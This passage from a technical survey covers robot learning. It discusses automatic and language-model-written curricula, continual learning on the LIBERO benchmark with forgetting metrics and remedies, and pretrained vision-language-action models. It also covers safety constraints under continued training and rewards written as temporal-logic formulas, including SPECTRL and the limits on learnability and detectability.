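
The order can also depend on how the learner is doing. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) chose tasks using measures of learning progress taken from research on intrinsic motivation. Curricula for robots often use a simpler measure, which is whether the robot succeeded at the last level. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on square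 tiles of terrain 8 metres across. The stairs had steps ranging from 5 cm on the easiest tiles to 20 cm on the hardest. Each robot started in the middle of a tile with instructions to walk in a certain direction at a certain speed.

A robot moved up a level if it walked off the edge of its tile, and down a level if it covered less than half the distance its instructed speed required. At 0.3 metres per second, for example, a robot should cover 6 metres in the 20 seconds allowed. If it walked straight towards a side, it would move up after 4 metres, move down if it covered less than 3, and otherwise stay at the same level. Robots that completed the top level returned to a random one. After 1,000 updates of the policy, the robots had reached the hardest level of every terrain, and the whole training took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

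More recently, researchers have used language models to write the curriculum. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eurekaverse had a language model propose harder and harder obstacle courses, and the resulting parkour skills worked on a real robot. *AURA* (2025) used several language-model agents to write training stages for a humanoid, and checked that each plan had a valid format before training began. *CRAFT* (2025) had a language model divide lifting a pot with two arms into approaching, grasping and lifting. The model then replaced the vague instruction to "get closer" to a handle with an instruction to minimise the measured distance to it, which is almost a reward function.

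*LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, July 2026) compares such curricula with human ones. In the study, a language model received a task in plain English and split it into subtasks. For each subtask, the model wrote a formal description, chose which features to vary, and listed some versions from easy to hard. For opening a drawer, for instance, it could vary how far the drawer had to open. An existing curriculum algorithm then decided which versions the robot practised. The robot earned a reward of 1 for completing a subtask and 0 otherwise.

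The researchers trained five policies per method on each of five simulated tasks and tested each policy 1,000 times. The table gives the average success rates in per cent.

| Task | Reward for the finished task only | Subtasks without a curriculum | Experts' detailed rewards | Experts' curriculum | Language model's curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 0 | 0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
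| Put a bowl on a plate | 0 | 11.8 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 90.7 |
| Put ketchup in a basket | 0 | 0 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| Turn on a stove and put a pot on it | 0 | 8.2 | 21.1 | 79.7 | 60.6 |
| Put a mug in a microwave and close it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.0 | 75.9 |

The language model's curriculum averaged 83 per cent over the five tasks, against 90 per cent for the experts' curriculum and 44 per cent for the experts' detailed rewards. Splitting the task into subtasks achieved little unless the robot also practised easier versions of each subtask.

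The study is good evidence that a curriculum can replace much of reward shaping. However, the experts who wrote the detailed rewards and the human curriculum were the researchers themselves, and they tested everything in simulation. Some results also varied widely. On the ketchup task, the margin of error for the experts' rewards was larger than their average result. The language model, GPT-4o mini, was a small model from 2024, so a newer one might close the gap with the human curriculum.

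### What the order leaves open

Heravi and colleagues did not have to shape rewards, but they still had to give the language model a complete vocabulary of true-or-false tests, such as whether a drawer is open by more than 30 cm. They name this as the method's main limitation. Success is defined by these tests, so unless one of them covers rough handling, a robot that slams the microwave door gets the same reward of 1 as a robot that closes it gently.

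Rudin and colleagues needed a reward with nine terms, including penalties for collisions and a bonus for longer steps, which made the walk look better. In both their system and the robot hand, only the reward specified what to avoid. For the hand, the penalty for dropping the cube was four times the reward for completing a goal.

The hand's curriculum gave little weight to drops. Suppose a policy reached all 50 goals in 96 of the 240 tests and dropped the cube before the first goal in the other 144. It would average 20 goals, enough for the program to make the task harder. A curriculum like this keeps training the robot near the limit of its ability, where it fails often. Dropping a simulated cube does no damage, but a robot that practised this way in a greengrocer's shop would bruise a lot of fruit.

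Someone also has to choose the final task. Narvekar and colleagues say the intermediate tasks should all be relevant to it, since practising an irrelevant task can make the robot worse at the final one. The shopkeeper who wants the robot to practise at night for unknown future jobs cannot name a final task. In *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) likewise distinguish curriculum learning, where the task sequence comes from outside the robot, from open-ended learning.

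Even relevant stages can waste time. In a hypothetical case, if a curriculum cuts training on the final task from ten hours to four but needs eight hours of preparation, the robot takes two hours longer overall. Narvekar and colleagues note that studies have usually left out the time and effort needed to create the curriculum, partly because a human designer's effort and knowledge are hard to measure. Heravi and colleagues mention that their experts needed several attempts and the language model needed only one, but somebody also had to write a good prompt.

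Automatic methods still require people to choose some settings. The robot hand's researchers no longer had to choose a range for each of more than 30 properties. They had far fewer numbers to set: the thresholds of 20 and 10, the step of 0.02 and the number of tests. They also chose which properties to vary, and the method cannot widen the range of a property the simulator leaves out. To compensate, they added random disturbances to the hand's movements and pushed the simulated cube around.

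A robot can also forget early stages while it learns later ones. Rudin and colleagues sent successful robots back to random levels partly to prevent this, and the hand's training ranges still included the original cube as they widened. Losing an early skill matters only if the final task depends on it or the robot still has to use it, as when a shop robot that has moved on to pears must also sort apples.

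## Lifelong learning: a robot taught one task after another

In lifelong learning, or continual learning as many researchers call it, a robot has to keep every skill it learns, whereas a curriculum exists for the sake of its final task. Ideally, a robot that can already sort apples also learns to sort pears faster. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of 130 simulated household tasks that has become the standard test of lifelong learning for robot arms.

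### What LIBERO tests

A robot that could once fetch juice from a fridge may fail after learning other tasks. It may no longer recognise the juice or find the fridge, or it may have forgotten how to open the door. Liu and colleagues call knowledge about things declarative and knowledge of how to do something procedural. They divided their tasks into four suites, three of which each vary one kind of knowledge and hold the rest fixed.

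| Suite | Tasks | What stays the same | What changes from task to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 10 | The objects, and the aim of putting a bowl on a plate | Which of two identical bowls to take, judged by its position |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | The layout, and the action of picking something up and placing it | The object |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10 | The objects and their positions | What the robot has to do with them |
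| LIBERO-100 | 100 | Nothing in particular | Objects, layouts, backgrounds and goals together |

The fourth suite contains 90 short tasks and 10 long ones. Researchers usually test lifelong learning on the 10 long tasks, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

Each task comes with a sentence, such as "Open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", and 50 demonstrations by people who steered the arm remotely. It also has a test of success, which for this sentence checks that the drawer is open and the bowl is in it. The policy learns by behaviour cloning and receives the sentence along with the camera images. When it moves on to the next task, it loses access to the full data from earlier tasks.

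### Scoring what the robot learns and loses

The robot trains on each task for 50 epochs (passes through the demonstrations). The researchers measure its success rate 11 times, once before training and then after every five epochs. They keep the best version and use its success rate for all later epochs.

Let K be the number of tasks. Write c(k, k, e) for the success rate on task k after e epochs of training on it, c(k, k) for the best of these rates, and c(t, k) for the success rate on task k after the robot has gone on to learn task t. Each task then gets three scores:

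- Forward transfer: FWT_k = (1/11) × the sum of c(k, k, e) over e = 0, 5, …, 50
- Forgetting, or negative backward transfer: NBT_k = 1/(K − k) × the sum of [c(k, k) − c(t, k)] over t = k + 1, …, K
- Area under the success curve: AUC_k = 1/(K − k + 1) × [FWT_k + the sum of c(t, k) over t = k + 1, …, K]

The score for the whole sequence is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a robot learns an apple task and then a pear task. Its success rate on apples is 0.8 after the first task and 0.3 after the second, so its forgetting score for apples is 0.5. If the 11 tests averaged 0.6 for apples and 0.7 for pears, the area score is (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45 for apples and 0.7 for pears, because no task follows pears. Averaged over both tasks, forward transfer is 0.65 and the area score is 0.575. The forgetting formula would divide by zero for the last task, so *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz,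 Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) sets that term to 0. The forgetting score for the sequence is then only (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, although the robot lost more than half of its success on apples.

The names of the scores can mislead. Forward transfer measures how quickly and how well the robot learns each task, whether or not the earlier tasks helped, because it doesn't compare the robot with one that starts from scratch. A low forgetting score may also mean that the robot had little to forget: a robot that never learned to sort apples scores 0, the same as one that learned the task and forgot none of it.

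### Why networks forget, and three remedies

A neural network can abruptly lose an earlier task as it learns a new one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) attributes this to training that changes the adjustable numbers, or weights, that the earlier task depends on. The network uses the same weights for every task. When it trains on pears, the algorithm changes whichever weights reduce the error on pears, even if apple sorting depends on them, because the error on apples is not part of the calculation.

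The simplest way to train a robot on one task after another is sequential fine-tuning, which keeps training the current weights without protecting them from being overwritten. Liu and colleagues compared it with one method from each of three families.

Experience replay keeps some of the old data and mixes it into the new. In LIBERO, each batch of 32 new examples came with 32 stored ones. The training error then includes apples again, but only the stored examples of them.

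Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps no old demonstrations for later training. It estimates how much each weight mattered to the earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. For task k, the robot minimises

L(θ) = L_k(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_k is the ordinary error on the new task, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the previous task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ is high if small changes to the weight strongly affect the probability the policy assigns to the demonstrated actions. Suppose λ is 100 and training moves two weights by 0.1 each. A weight with importance 4 adds 50 × 4 × 0.01 = 2 to the loss, while a weight with importance 0.01 adds only 0.005. Training therefore tends to change the less important weight.

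PackNet gives each task its own weights. After training on a task, it keeps the most important 25 per cent of the available weights, trains those for another 50 epochs and freezes them. Later tasks can't change the frozen weights, so each new task has fewer left to train. If every task takes a quarter of what is left, about 7.5 per cent of the weights are still free when the tenth task starts.

The table shows results for two suites with the network design that performed best overall. Training on all tasks at once serves as a reference, because it breaks the rule that tasks arrive one by one.

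| Method | Goal: forward transfer | Goal: forgetting | Goal: area | Long: forward transfer | Long: forgetting | Long: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Experience replay | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| EWC | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| PackNet | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| All tasks at once | – | – | 0.80 | – | – | 0.48 |

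Sequential fine-tuning had the highest forward transfer in all four suites. This surprised the researchers, because it meant that every remedy for forgetting made the robot worse at learning new tasks. But sequential fine-tuning also caused the most forgetting, so the robot was good at its latest task but poor at earlier ones. Both replay and PackNet had higher area scores in every suite.

EWC did worst on that score. It appears to forget less than replay on the long tasks because the robot had hardly learned them. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the original EWC work on images of handwritten digits and found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting and only slightly slowed new learning. That success evidently did not carry over to robot arms. PackNet forgot least but fell behind replay on the long tasks, perhaps because too few free weights remained to learn them.

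Two smaller findings matter for a robot in a shop. The order of the tasks changed the results, and a shop robot has to learn jobs in whatever order they come up. The wording of the instructions made no significant difference. The robot learned about as well when the researchers replaced each task's description with a label such as "Task 5", because it used the description only to identify the task and learned what the task was from the demonstrations.

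### Do large pretrained models forget less?

The LIBERO networks were small, and training them on the 90 short tasks beforehand sometimes made later learning worse. Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train these models first on images and text from the internet, then usually on a large collection of robot demonstrations.

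The most detailed comparison is in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Huihan Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests two pretrained models, Pi0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, alongside three small policies trained from scratch. Each learned the ten tasks of a LIBERO suite in the same order, replaying 1,000 stored samples per task, about 20 per cent of the data. The table gives averages over four suites.

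| Model | Success rate | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.919 | 0.027 |
| Pi0 | 0.768 | −0.016 |
| Small diffusion policy | 0.696 | 0.127 |
| Small transformer | 0.585 | 0.245 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.508 | 0.193 |

The negative score means that Pi0 became slightly better at old tasks while it learned new ones. With only 2 per cent of the data stored, the large models' forgetting rose to between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for the small ones. The paper reports zero forgetting even at 2 per cent, which fits its best cases better than its averages. With 0.2 per cent stored, every model forgot almost everything.

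Pretrained models still needed replay. Without stored data, forgetting on LIBERO-Object was 0.70 for Pi0 and 0.75 for GR00T, and EWC barely helped. With the full store, a version of Pi0 trained from scratch also forgot nothing on average over three suites, so pretraining was not the only reason for the low forgetting scores. But its success rate was 0.66, against 0.86 for the pretrained version. When stored data is plentiful, pretraining mainly helps the robot learn, and its effect on forgetting becomes important as the store shrinks.

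Some of the forgetting was also easy to reverse. Huihan Liu and colleagues let Pi0 forget a task, then retrained it on that task, reusing the image-and-language part of the network as the later task had left it. Pi0 regained its best performance in 6 to 11 per cent of the original training steps. The small transformer needed 33 to 187 per cent, and in three of the four suites it took longer to relearn the task than to learn it the first time. Pi0's retraining used all of the task's demonstrations, so someone would have to keep them.

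Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about replay in *Simple Recipe Works*. They used plain sequential fine-tuning to train a pretrained model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and stored no data. Forgetting was 0.3 percentage points on LIBERO-Spatial, 1.0 on LIBERO-Object and −2.4 on the long tasks. Final success rates were 81, 93 and 90 per cent, close to the 86, 96 and 91 per cent from training on all tasks together.

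The two studies trained their models differently. Huihan Liu's group had them imitate recordings, while Hu's group had the robot learn from its own current attempts. Hu and colleagues also limited how far training could change the network, through a technique known as low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original table of weights W₀ fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin tables:

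W = W₀ + BA

If a table had 1,000 by 1,000 weights and the thin tables were 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, training would adjust 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Hu and colleagues report that forgetting rose considerably when they removed the pretraining, the low-rank correction or the learning from the robot's own attempts. The starting point probably helped too. Before this training, the model already succeeded in 57, 56 and 83 per cent of attempts in the three suites, so it was improving skills it partly had. The result is weaker evidence about a robot that has to learn something it can't do at all.

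Ruiz and colleagues pose a more serious challenge to the optimistic picture. They repeated the replay experiment with Pi0 and confirmed its near-zero forgetting, with scores between −0.036 and 0.026. But when they tested the same tasks under altered conditions, such as a different camera angle, lighting, starting position for the arm or wording of the instruction, the forgetting scores were 0.40 on LIBERO-Spatial, 0.48 on LIBERO-Object, 0.42 on LIBERO-Goal and 0.16 on the long tasks. Success under altered conditions was lower from the start, and it often fell to about zero once the robot had learned one or two more tasks.

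Their explanation is that the stored examples all come from the original conditions, so rehearsing them may preserve the skill there while the ability to cope with other conditions decays. They also tried to read the object's position from the network's internal activity. A simple decoder fitted to normal scenes failed on altered ones, but a decoder fitted to altered scenes recovered much of the information. The network still represented the object's position, but apparently in a form that the part producing the movements could no longer use.

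A shopkeeper should be more worried by this result than reassured by the near-zero scores, because a shop looks different every morning. But all of these experiments were run in simulation, mostly with sequences of ten tasks.

### What people still have to supply

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the tasks and their order, and told the robot when one task ended and the next began. Lifelong learning describes how to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, but it gives a robot left alone no basis for choosing what to practise. Open-ended learning addresses this by having the robot set its own goals.

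Each task also needs its own definition of success. LIBERO's 130 tasks required 6,500 demonstrations and a set of true-or-false conditions for each task. Hu and colleagues used no demonstrations during later training but needed a program to determine when to give the reward of 1.

People sometimes want a robot to lose a skill, too. Suppose the shopkeeper taught the robot to stack empty crates by the back door and then found out that they block the fire exit. If further training removes the habit, the forgetting score goes up as if the robot had become worse, because the LIBERO scores have no way to mark a skill as unwanted. PackNet has frozen the weights behind the habit, EWC penalises changes to them, and replay keeps training the robot on stacking until somebody deletes the stored examples. Pi0's fast relearning suggests that a skill can survive in the network even after the robot has stopped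 showing it.

### Whether a prohibition survives further training

A robot should obey a ban on breaking things whatever its task, but its network stores the ban in the same weights as everything else. The LIBERO experiments don't measure what happens to such a ban, because they check only whether the robot finished the task. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulation in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. An arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three tasks, with a coffee mug standing between it and its target. At each step the arm incurred a cost equal to the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 for a mug lying flat. This rule stayed the same throughout.

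One of the methods, constrained policy optimisation, tries to keep the average cost below a limit while it maximises the reward. Violations jumped when the task switched from the tap to the button, and jumped again when the button task came round a second time. The second jump is better evidence that the arm had forgotten how to keep the rule, because the first could mean that it had never practised avoiding the mug on the way to a button.

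The researchers also tested their own method, Safe EWC, which subtracts five times the cost from the reward and adds the EWC penalty, so that the weights behind careful behaviour become harder to change. Violations no longer jumped at the switch, but the arm completed its tasks only 14 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for constrained policy optimisation. Its total cost was a little over a third as high, but an arm that seldom completes a task also has fewer chances to knock over a mug. The method with the lowest cost had a success rate of 1 per cent. The costs varied so much between runs and tasks that the exact ratios mean little.

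The trade-off was milder in a simpler test, where a simulated two-legged runner had to stay below a speed limit while the researchers removed and restored its legs. Safe EWC broke the limit least of the eight methods and still earned about 78 per cent of the highest reward.

Coursey and colleagues also tried selective forgetting. In another version of EWC, they divided the importance of each recorded action by its cost plus one. Behaviour from moments when the mug lay flat therefore received 1/91 of the usual protection, which left later training free to overwrite it. The arm still tipped the mug about as much as under ordinary EWC. The weaker protection allowed the robot to unlearn the tipping, but the reward in this version included no penalty that would train it to do so.

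These experiments allowed some violations of the prohibition and expressed it as a cost that a program could calculate at every step. None of the studies tested whether a pretrained model told in words to keep away from the mug still does so after learning ten more tasks.

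## A task written as a logical formula: the toast-placing robot

In the coffee-mug experiments, Coursey and colleagues described the task with a reward and the prohibition with a separate cost. A single logical formula can express both. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) used one to teach a real robot to put a slice of bread in a toaster.

They wrote it in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen over time and in what order. Computer scientists originally used such logics to check whether a finished system behaved correctly. Here the formula is written first, and the robot has to learn behaviour that satisfies it.

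### The formula for placing toast

A formula starts from tests that are true or false at a single moment, such as "the gripper is in the slot". Ordinary logical words (not, and, or, if) combine these tests, and temporal operators state when they have to hold:

- "Eventually A" means that A holds at one moment or more.
- "Always A" means that A holds at every moment.
- "A until B" means that B happens at some point and A holds at every moment before it.
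- "A then B" means that B happens at some point and A holds at least once before it.

Another operator, "next", refers to the following time step. In some related logics, every operator needs a time limit. Li and colleagues left out this requirement because it would force a designer who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge to decide how long opening the door may take. If the limit were too short for the robot's motors, the robot would fail at a job it could otherwise do.

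The toast formula joins four requirements with "and":

1. Always keep the gripper out of the regions that the table and the toaster's body occupy.
2. Eventually reach the slot.
3. Keep the gripper closed until it reaches the slot.
4. Always, if the gripper is in the slot, keep it open from the next moment on.

Each region is a box defined by minimum and maximum coordinates, and cameras tracked the gripper's position. The formula doesn't mention the bread, which the researchers did not track. A robot that moved an empty gripper to the slot and opened it there would satisfy all four requirements.

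### Turning the formula into a number

A reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise would be as sparse as the simplest Lego reward. Li and colleagues instead calculated the formula's robustness degree, which measures by how much an attempt satisfies or violates the formula. It is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails. A program can calculate it from the formula using fixed rules.

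| Part of the formula | Its score |
|---|---|
| A quantity f is less than a limit c | c − f |
| Not A | Minus the score of A |
| A and B | The lower of the two scores |
| A or B | The higher of the two scores |
| Eventually A | The highest score of A at any moment |
| Always A | The lowest score of A at any moment |
| A until B | For each moment, the lower of B's score then and A's lowest score before then; the highest of these results counts |
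| A then B | The same, but with A's highest score before then |

Suppose a gripper must eventually come within 0.1 m of a goal and always stay more than 0.3 m from an obstacle. An attempt with three moments might look like this, with distances in metres.

| Moment | Distance to goal | Goal score (0.1 − distance) | Distance to obstacle | Obstacle score (distance − 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
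| 2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

"Eventually" takes the highest goal score, 0.05, and "always" takes the lowest obstacle score, also 0.05. "And" takes the lower of the two, so the robustness is 0.05 and the formula holds. If the gripper had passed 0.2 m from the obstacle at the second moment instead of 0.35 m, the obstacle score for that moment and the robustness of the whole attempt would both be −0.1.

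Getting closer to the goal could not make up for that −0.1, whereas extra sorting could make up for the fruit robot's bruises. However, training maximises the average robustness over many attempts, so high scores in some attempts can still make up for a violation in another. Suppose one policy always scores 0.02, while another scores 0.08 in nine attempts out of ten and −0.1 in the tenth. The second has the higher average, 0.062 against 0.02, although it comes too close to the obstacle in one attempt out of ten.

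### Comparison with hand-written rewards

Li and colleagues first compared the two approaches on a simulated arm that moved in a plane. One hand-written reward gave 5 points for being at the goal and subtracted 2 for being inside an obstacle. Another was a weighted sum of the distances to the goal and the obstacles. They searched systematically for good weights and reported the best result.

When the arm had to reach one goal and stay there, the well-tuned distance reward did about as well as the formula. The formula did much better when the arm had to visit three goals in order without returning to any of them. The reward with fixed points was too sparse for the arm to learn anything useful on this task.

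The real robot was a Baxter with a seven-jointed arm. It trained for 80 rounds of ten attempts, each about six seconds long, for a total of roughly 80 minutes of movement. For comparison, the researchers wrote a reward that added up three weighted terms at every step: closeness to the slot, distance from the toaster, and whether the gripper was closed before it came within 3 cm of the slot and open afterwards. In ten test runs, the policy trained on the formula succeeded every time, while the one trained on the hand-written reward failed because it had not learned when to open the gripper.

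This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task and one rival reward. Li and colleagues tuned the rival's weights by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical robot was impractical, so other weights might have worked better. In the simulated tests, they also measured every policy by its robustness, which only the formula-trained policies had learned to maximise.

They also removed the toaster during training, so the arm could pass through the space where the toaster would have stood, and its score dropped further the deeper it went. The rule "always avoid the toaster" therefore described the behaviour they wanted after training, and the robot could break it while learning. Removing the obstacles isn't practical in a shop, where the shopkeeper can't take away everything breakable before a robot starts practising.

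The formula didn't completely remove the problem of weights either. The gripper's opening ran from 0 to 100, while the arm's distances were fractions of a metre. Suppose the gripper is 40 units too far open and the arm is 0.3 m from the slot. The scores are −40 and −0.3, and since "and" takes the lower one, moving the arm closer doesn't change the combined score. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper's score by hand so that the requirements counted about equally. A designer who uses a formula no longer chooses weights for a sum, but the choice of units similarly affects how much each requirement counts.

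### The trouble with scoring the worst moment

In the worked example, the attempt that passed too close to the obstacle had a robustness of −0.1, although it reached the goal. Another attempt might pass equally close and come no closer than 0.2 m to the goal. Its best goal score would be 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so its robustness would also be −0.1. The learning algorithm can't use these scores to rank the first attempt above the second, although the first was better.

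The score is also available only after the attempt ends. The toast robot received one number for 100 time steps, so the algorithm had to infer from many attempts which movements mattered. A small improvement at any moment other than the worst usually leaves that number unchanged.

Li and colleagues saw an advantage in this, because it directs training to whatever currently holds the robot back. That is helpful when one requirement is clearly the problem, but it wastes information when several need work. In a follow-up, Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, replaced the exact minimum with a smooth approximation:

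min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ))

A larger β brings the result closer to the true minimum. For the goal score of 0.05 and the three obstacle scores of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the formula gives about −0.13 instead of −0.1 when β is 9, one of the values the researchers used. The result is less exact, but every score now affects it. A tiny improvement in the score at the worst moment raises the result by 74 per cent of that improvement. The figure is 19 per cent for the goal score and 7 per cent for the other two moments combined.

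The smoothed method did about as well as training on the exact robustness when a simulated car had to reach one goal. When the car had to visit three goals in order, the smoothed method learned faster and produced a better policy.

### SPECTRL: adding a memory of what is done

Smoothing does not help a robot that must act differently in the same place at different stages of a task. If it has to visit a shelf, return to the door and then go to the till, it needs to remember whether it has been to the shelf to choose its next move from the door. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) describes a tool called SPECTRL that adds this memory automatically.

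A user writes a specification from four constructions: achieve something, do a task while ensuring that a condition holds throughout, do one task after another, or do either of two tasks. A drone might have to fly to q, take a photograph and return to its owner at p without hitting a building O or running out of battery. Leaving out the photograph, the specification is

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0).

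SPECTRL compiles this into a task monitor, a small program that tracks which stages are complete. The drone's monitor has one state each for "not yet at q", "has been to q", checking the conditions, and "finished". It also stores four numbers: how well the drone reached q, how well it reached p, and its smallest distance from the building and lowest fuel level so far. The final reward is the smallest of the four.

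The policy receives the monitor's state along with its observations, and uses a separate small neural network for each monitor state. The policy also determines when a stage counts as complete. A drone that has just come within range of q can move closer before marking q as reached, which gives it a higher score for that stage.

An unfinished attempt would earn nothing useful from the final reward, so SPECTRL adds partial credit. Its score for an unfinished attempt is

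closest approach to the next stage + 2C(d − D) + L.

Here d is the number of stages completed, and D is the number needed to finish. The first term always lies between −C and C, and L is lower than the score of any finished attempt. If C is 10, D is 3 and L is 0, an attempt that completes no stages scores between −70 and −50. An attempt that completes one stage scores between −50 and −30, and one that completes two scores between −30 and −10. Finished attempts score above 0. An attempt that gets stuck at a later stage therefore never scores lower than one that gets stuck at an earlier stage.

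SPECTRL counts only the closest the robot gets to the next stage, so the robot gains nothing by waiting, unlike the Lego arm that held on to its brick. The user still has to supply a way to measure closeness for each basic test, such as the distance to q.

Jothimurugan and colleagues tried seven specifications on a simulated robot moving in a plane, with five training runs for each. For five of the specifications, every run reached a success rate close to 100 per cent. For the two longest, with four and five targets in sequence, four out of five runs did. Without the partial credit, the robot could learn only if it finished the task by chance.

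They also trained policies directly on the robustness score. These policies did about as well on some of the short tasks but poorly on the three longest, which needed memory. The comparison is a little unfair to the toast experiment, because Li and colleagues used a policy that could behave differently at each time step, while this one depended only on the robot's current state. But it does show that a correct score isn't enough if the policy's input doesn't include which stage of the task the robot has reached.

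Toro Icarte and colleagues had introduced a similar idea, the reward machine, in 2018. The user defines a set of stages, the events that lead from one to another, and a reward function for each stage. For the fruit robot, the stages could be "no pear in the gripper", "holding a pear" and "pear in the crate". The stages give the robot the memory that a Markov reward lacks. One learning step can also update the policies for several tasks at once. According to Jothimurugan and colleagues, the main differences are that SPECTRL builds the stages from the specification and can store measurements such as the lowest fuel level, whereas a reward machine stores only the current stage.

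### What learning cannot guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, for most formulas, it is impossible to guarantee that a robot will satisfy the formula after enough practice. LTL stands for linear temporal logic, the standard version, in which "always" and "eventually" cover an unlimited future.

The guarantee considered here is "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of practice steps may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on unknown details of the environment.

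A robot has two buttons and the instruction "eventually open the door". Each press of one button has a probability p of opening the door, and each press of the other has the same probability of locking it for ever. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot will succeed in the end if it keeps pressing the right button, but it can't tell which one that is until it has seen at least one of them work. The chance of seeing this in N presses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the chance after 10,000 presses is about 1 per cent, and in the other 99 per cent of cases the robot can only guess. More practice would help for this value of p, but for any fixed amount of practice there is a smaller p that would probably still leave the robot guessing.

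The same argument applies to "never lock the door" but not to "open the door within 100 presses". If p is one in a million, even the right button succeeds in only about one in 10,000 attempts, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. Yang and colleagues proved that the formulas with a guarantee are exactly those whose truth can always be settled within a fixed number of steps. Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, write some tasks in this form: reach the goal within H steps, and avoid every obstacle during those steps.

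The toast formula also meets this condition, because each attempt ends after 100 steps. However, the theorem assumes a finite number of states, so it doesn't directly apply to a real arm. The shopkeeper's rule that the robot must never hurt anyone has no time limit. Limiting it to one shift at a time would make it learnable in this sense, although learning it could still take far too many steps.

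Designers can also assume something about the environment, such as a minimum value for p, or replace the formula with a reward that approximates it. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews several such rewards. The policies that score best on them match the formula only as certain settings approach a limit that no program can reach. The translation from formula to reward can also be wrong. A method published in 2014 turned LTL formulas into rewards, and in 2019 other researchers found cases where the reward did not match the formula.

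### What the robot can detect

Every basic test in a formula needs a detector, which decides from sensor data whether the test is true. Yang and colleagues assume the detector is available, as does most of the theory. The detector in the toast experiment was simple because cameras measured the gripper's position and the regions were boxes. A detector for "the pear is bruised" would be much harder to build.

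The operators can magnify a detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector for bruised fruit gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, independently each time. Over 100 checks, "always no bruise" fails by mistake about 10 per cent of the time. If the robot checks 20 times a second through an eight-hour day, a false alarm is practically certain. One false detection is enough to satisfy "eventually" by mistake, so a robot that learns by trial and error may learn to produce the false detection.

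Better detectors don't always solve the problem, because some tasks depend on facts that the robot's sensors never register. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, give the example of a robot in a corridor of ten cells. It can move left or right, has no sensors, and may start anywhere. Its task is to visit cell 1 at some point, which can be written as a simple formula about the robot's true position, "eventually in cell 1".

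Suppose the robot only moves right. It has completed the task if it started in cell 1, but never will if it started in cell 2. Its record of actions and observations is the same in both cases, so no formula about that record can separate success from failure. The robot could still complete the task by moving left nine times, which brings it to cell 1 from any starting point, but it can't judge every attempt correctly. For the robot to learn, something outside the corridor would have to provide the score, much as the cameras did for the toast robot.

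Sakçak and colleagues also point out that two formulas can look identical but mean different things. "In cell 1" may mean that the robot is there, or only that its data are consistent with being there. Likewise, for the shopkeeper's robot, "no person within reach" could mean that nobody is there, or only that the camera hasn't seen anybody.

### Who writes the formula

Few shopkeepers could write the toast formula, and small differences in wording can change what the robot must do. In another example from Sakçak and colleagues, a robot has to work out where it is. If it must "eventually always" know its position, then from some point on it never gets lost. If it must "always eventually" know its position, it can get lost repeatedly, as long as it finds its position again each time.

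Researchers now use language models to translate ordinary sentences into formulas. In *T3 Planner* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the formula, and people trained in formal methods then checked its grammar and meaning. The work is quicker this way but still needs experts.

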